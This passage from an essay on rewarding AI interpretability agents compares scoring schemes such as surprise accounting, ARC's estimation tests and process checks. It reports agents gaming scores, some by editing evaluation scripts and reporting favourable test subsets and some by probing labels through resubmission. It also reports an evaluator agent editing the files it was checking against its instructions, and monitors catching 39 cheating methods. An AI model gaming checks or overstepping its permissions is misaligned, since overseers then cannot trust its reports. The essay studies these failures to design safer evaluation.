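| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last explanation is complete. One half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other, and "this or its opposite" is always true.

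The statement "it always outputs TRUE" is much shorter and predicts every result, so it would score higher under a reward for compressing behaviour. Surprise accounting gives it no credit, because it doesn't use the gates to explain any of the 256 results. The same rule would exclude a small copy of a language model, because the copy's agreement with the original would itself need explaining.

The table also shows a practical difficulty for training. The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the full explanation, but noticing it lowers the total by only 0.08 bits until the agent also finds the next pattern. An agent that improves its explanation one step at a time would have almost no incentive to continue.

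An agent could also try to cheat through its choice of language. Encoding the OR gate in one bit assumes that the gate could only have been AND or OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, encoding it would take four bits. An agent free to choose its own notation could define one short symbol for its entire explanation. The grader therefore has to fix the language in advance, but nobody has found a principled way to choose one for neural networks.

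Methods that work on real networks replace the ideal measure with approximations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tries to split a network's weights into simple components, with as few as possible needed for any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which describes another such method, warns that a short description of the weights in use isn't the same as a short description of the computation, and calls its own measures of simplicity "merely a proxy". An agent rewarded on these measures could exploit the difference, as SAE training does with reconstruction and sparsity.

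### How far surprise accounting has got

ARC can explain only tiny networks by this standard. The smallest worked example in ARC's *AlgZoo* is a network with 10 parameters that finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC's explanation of its accuracy has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs and sizes of parameters, four from comparing coefficients, and 22 from two pairs of coefficients that happen to agree to within about one part in 2,000. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training put into the network, and thinks that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

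ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It has put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but doesn't fully understand it. Researchers can't yet work out the score for a network this small, so it can't serve as a reward for explaining a language model.

In practice, ARC now relies more on another test, which measures how accurately an explanation lets us estimate a network's average output with a given amount of computation. The explanation should at least match random sampling, which means running the network many times. For the 10-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. Estimating that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

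ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out the obvious way to cheat on this test, which is to write the answer into the explanation. The grader therefore draws a random context *c*, such as part of the input, and asks for the average output in that context. If *μ* is the true average and *g* the estimate, the estimate has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(g_c - \mu_c)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_c\big],$$

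where Var is the variance of the output within a context and *k* is roughly the number of runs that the same computation would pay for. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling.

A sampling algorithm would match this standard without explaining anything. Common statistical methods, such as using a copy of the network that takes less compute to run to cancel some of the noise, could even beat it. ARC therefore also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", meaning that it is derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on all 100 test inputs, the sampling estimate is that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate can count only those 100 cases unless the network's structure gives a reason to extend the result to other inputs.

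ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so a program can't enforce the requirement. Its rule of thumb, which it admits isn't entirely correct, is that a mechanistic method avoids random sampling. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, allows random choices about which parts of a network to examine, as long as the method doesn't generalise from them. Winer also reports that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator. The group also hasn't spent much time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot.

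Any such method may fail on some networks. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that inspecting it reveals nothing beyond its behaviour, and this could in principle apply to a network's weights. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching structure form during training, but an interpretability agent that receives only the finished network could not do this.

### Checking the research itself

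A grader can also examine how an agent reached its conclusions. This departs from a pure outcome reward, but it can catch invented results that a final score would miss. MechEvalAgent, the evaluating agent that Bai and colleagues built on Claude Code, uses pass-or-fail checklists for three properties:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan, and whether the results support the conclusions.
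- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether an agent that hasn't read the report gets the same results.
- **Generalisation:** whether the findings hold for new data, a new model or a related task.

Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 80% of the time. Without the code, or without being able to run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average. Two judges who each failed 27% of items at random, roughly the average failure rate on the consistency checks, would agree about 60% of the time by chance.

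MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, and 51 that they missed. One report on the name-completion circuit stated that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another gave a main score calculated on only the first 20 examples, without mentioning this. The experts caught some problems that the agent missed, such as a reported effect that came from one translation task instead of the average over all tasks. Three of the researchers served as the experts, and each piece of work was judged by only one of them.

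Running the code matters because a research agent's own account of its score is unreliable. In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve published results using the original papers, code and data. In 5 of 12 tasks, agents seriously gamed the evaluation. Some reported results for only a favourable part of the test set, and others changed the evaluation script.

The evaluator can misbehave too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking, which its instructions forbade, in order to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access.

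A research agent could pass every process check by reporting something trivial. For example, it could correctly run an experiment showing that early layers respond differently to French and English, then repeat it on five models. The work would be coherent, reproducible and general, but we would learn almost nothing new from it. Process checks are therefore better as a condition for receiving a reward than as the reward itself.

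### What agents do with alignment scores

Two experiments on alignment training give better evidence of what happens when research agents optimise a score for days. In the first, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to train a strong model using only the error-prone labels of a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The agents were scored on what fraction of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

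On data about which chatbot answers people prefer, the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak model.
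- On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked.
- They trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted. If the score rose, the new label was correct.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours. The shortcuts in the maths and programming data also worked on maths problems from another source and on harder programming problems, so a standard test on less familiar data would not have exposed them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to game, then tried two of the resulting ideas on maths and programming. The best idea worked on both, but the other failed on programming. When they tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was within the noise.

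The second experiment, from August 2026, had much stronger protections. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrain small open models to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents optimised for three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions or knowing that a further benchmark existed. A monitor read their code before each run, and a separate program did the scoring.

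The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't ignore the hardest benchmark. A method that achieved 90%, 90% and 0% would score zero, even though its ordinary average is 60%, while one that achieved 50% on all three would score 50%.

The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in almost all open-ended audits, where an AI auditor invented new scenarios. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

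Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

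The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those reran the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was reported as a result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The test meant to protect the models' general abilities had a subtler problem. It was applied to each method separately, so it could miss a drop that all of them shared. It rejected a method only if the drop on a benchmark was clearly larger than the noise, in practice more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and every method passed. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, ten falls in a row would happen about once in a thousand times.

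### What carries over to explanations

Several of these protections would work for interpretability agents: hidden tests of a different kind, a separate scorer, and a geometric mean over several metrics. Another especially useful protection is that each of Chen's agents had to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results, and could not change it afterwards. An interpretability agent could likewise be required to predict which intervention will break a behaviour, and by how much, before running it. That would stop it from inventing an explanation after seeing the result.

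The success itself is harder to transfer. These experiments produced a retrained model, and people can benefit from a less deceptive model without knowing why the training worked. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the August paper, has an important limit in its title, since "well-characterized" here means that the failures already had good benchmarks. Explanations have no comparable benchmark, and their value depends on somebody understanding them.

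The table compares how each design would treat five things an agent might submit. "Yes" means the submission could earn a substantial reward or, for process checks, could pass. The surprise accounting column applies only if researchers have solved the problems described above.

| Submission | Hidden tasks | Compression of behaviour | Surprise accounting | Process checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large store of the target's answers | Yes, if the tasks resemble them | No | No | Yes |
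| A small network that imitates the target | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A true but trivial finding | No | No | No | Yes |
| A correct explanation that nobody can read | Yes | Yes, if short | Yes | Yes |
| A correct and readable explanation | Yes, if it helps the second agent | Yes, if short | Yes | Yes |

Giving the baseline free preparation would remove much of the first two submissions' reward on hidden tasks. Requiring both a process check and a gain on hidden tasks would exclude the third. No column distinguishes the last two rows. The unreadable explanation may score higher, because it can include predictive details that a readable one would omit. ARC accepts this because it wants explanations that an algorithm can use, and it expects that they could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

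Wen, Qiu and colleagues found their agents' ideas easy enough to follow, but they expect that rewarding only outcomes would produce ideas people can't readily verify, and that science would then become "merely hill-climbing". They suggest also training agents to be legible. For an interpretability agent, that would mean adding a reader to the reward, which would introduce the risks of persuasion, leaked answers and shared blind spots.
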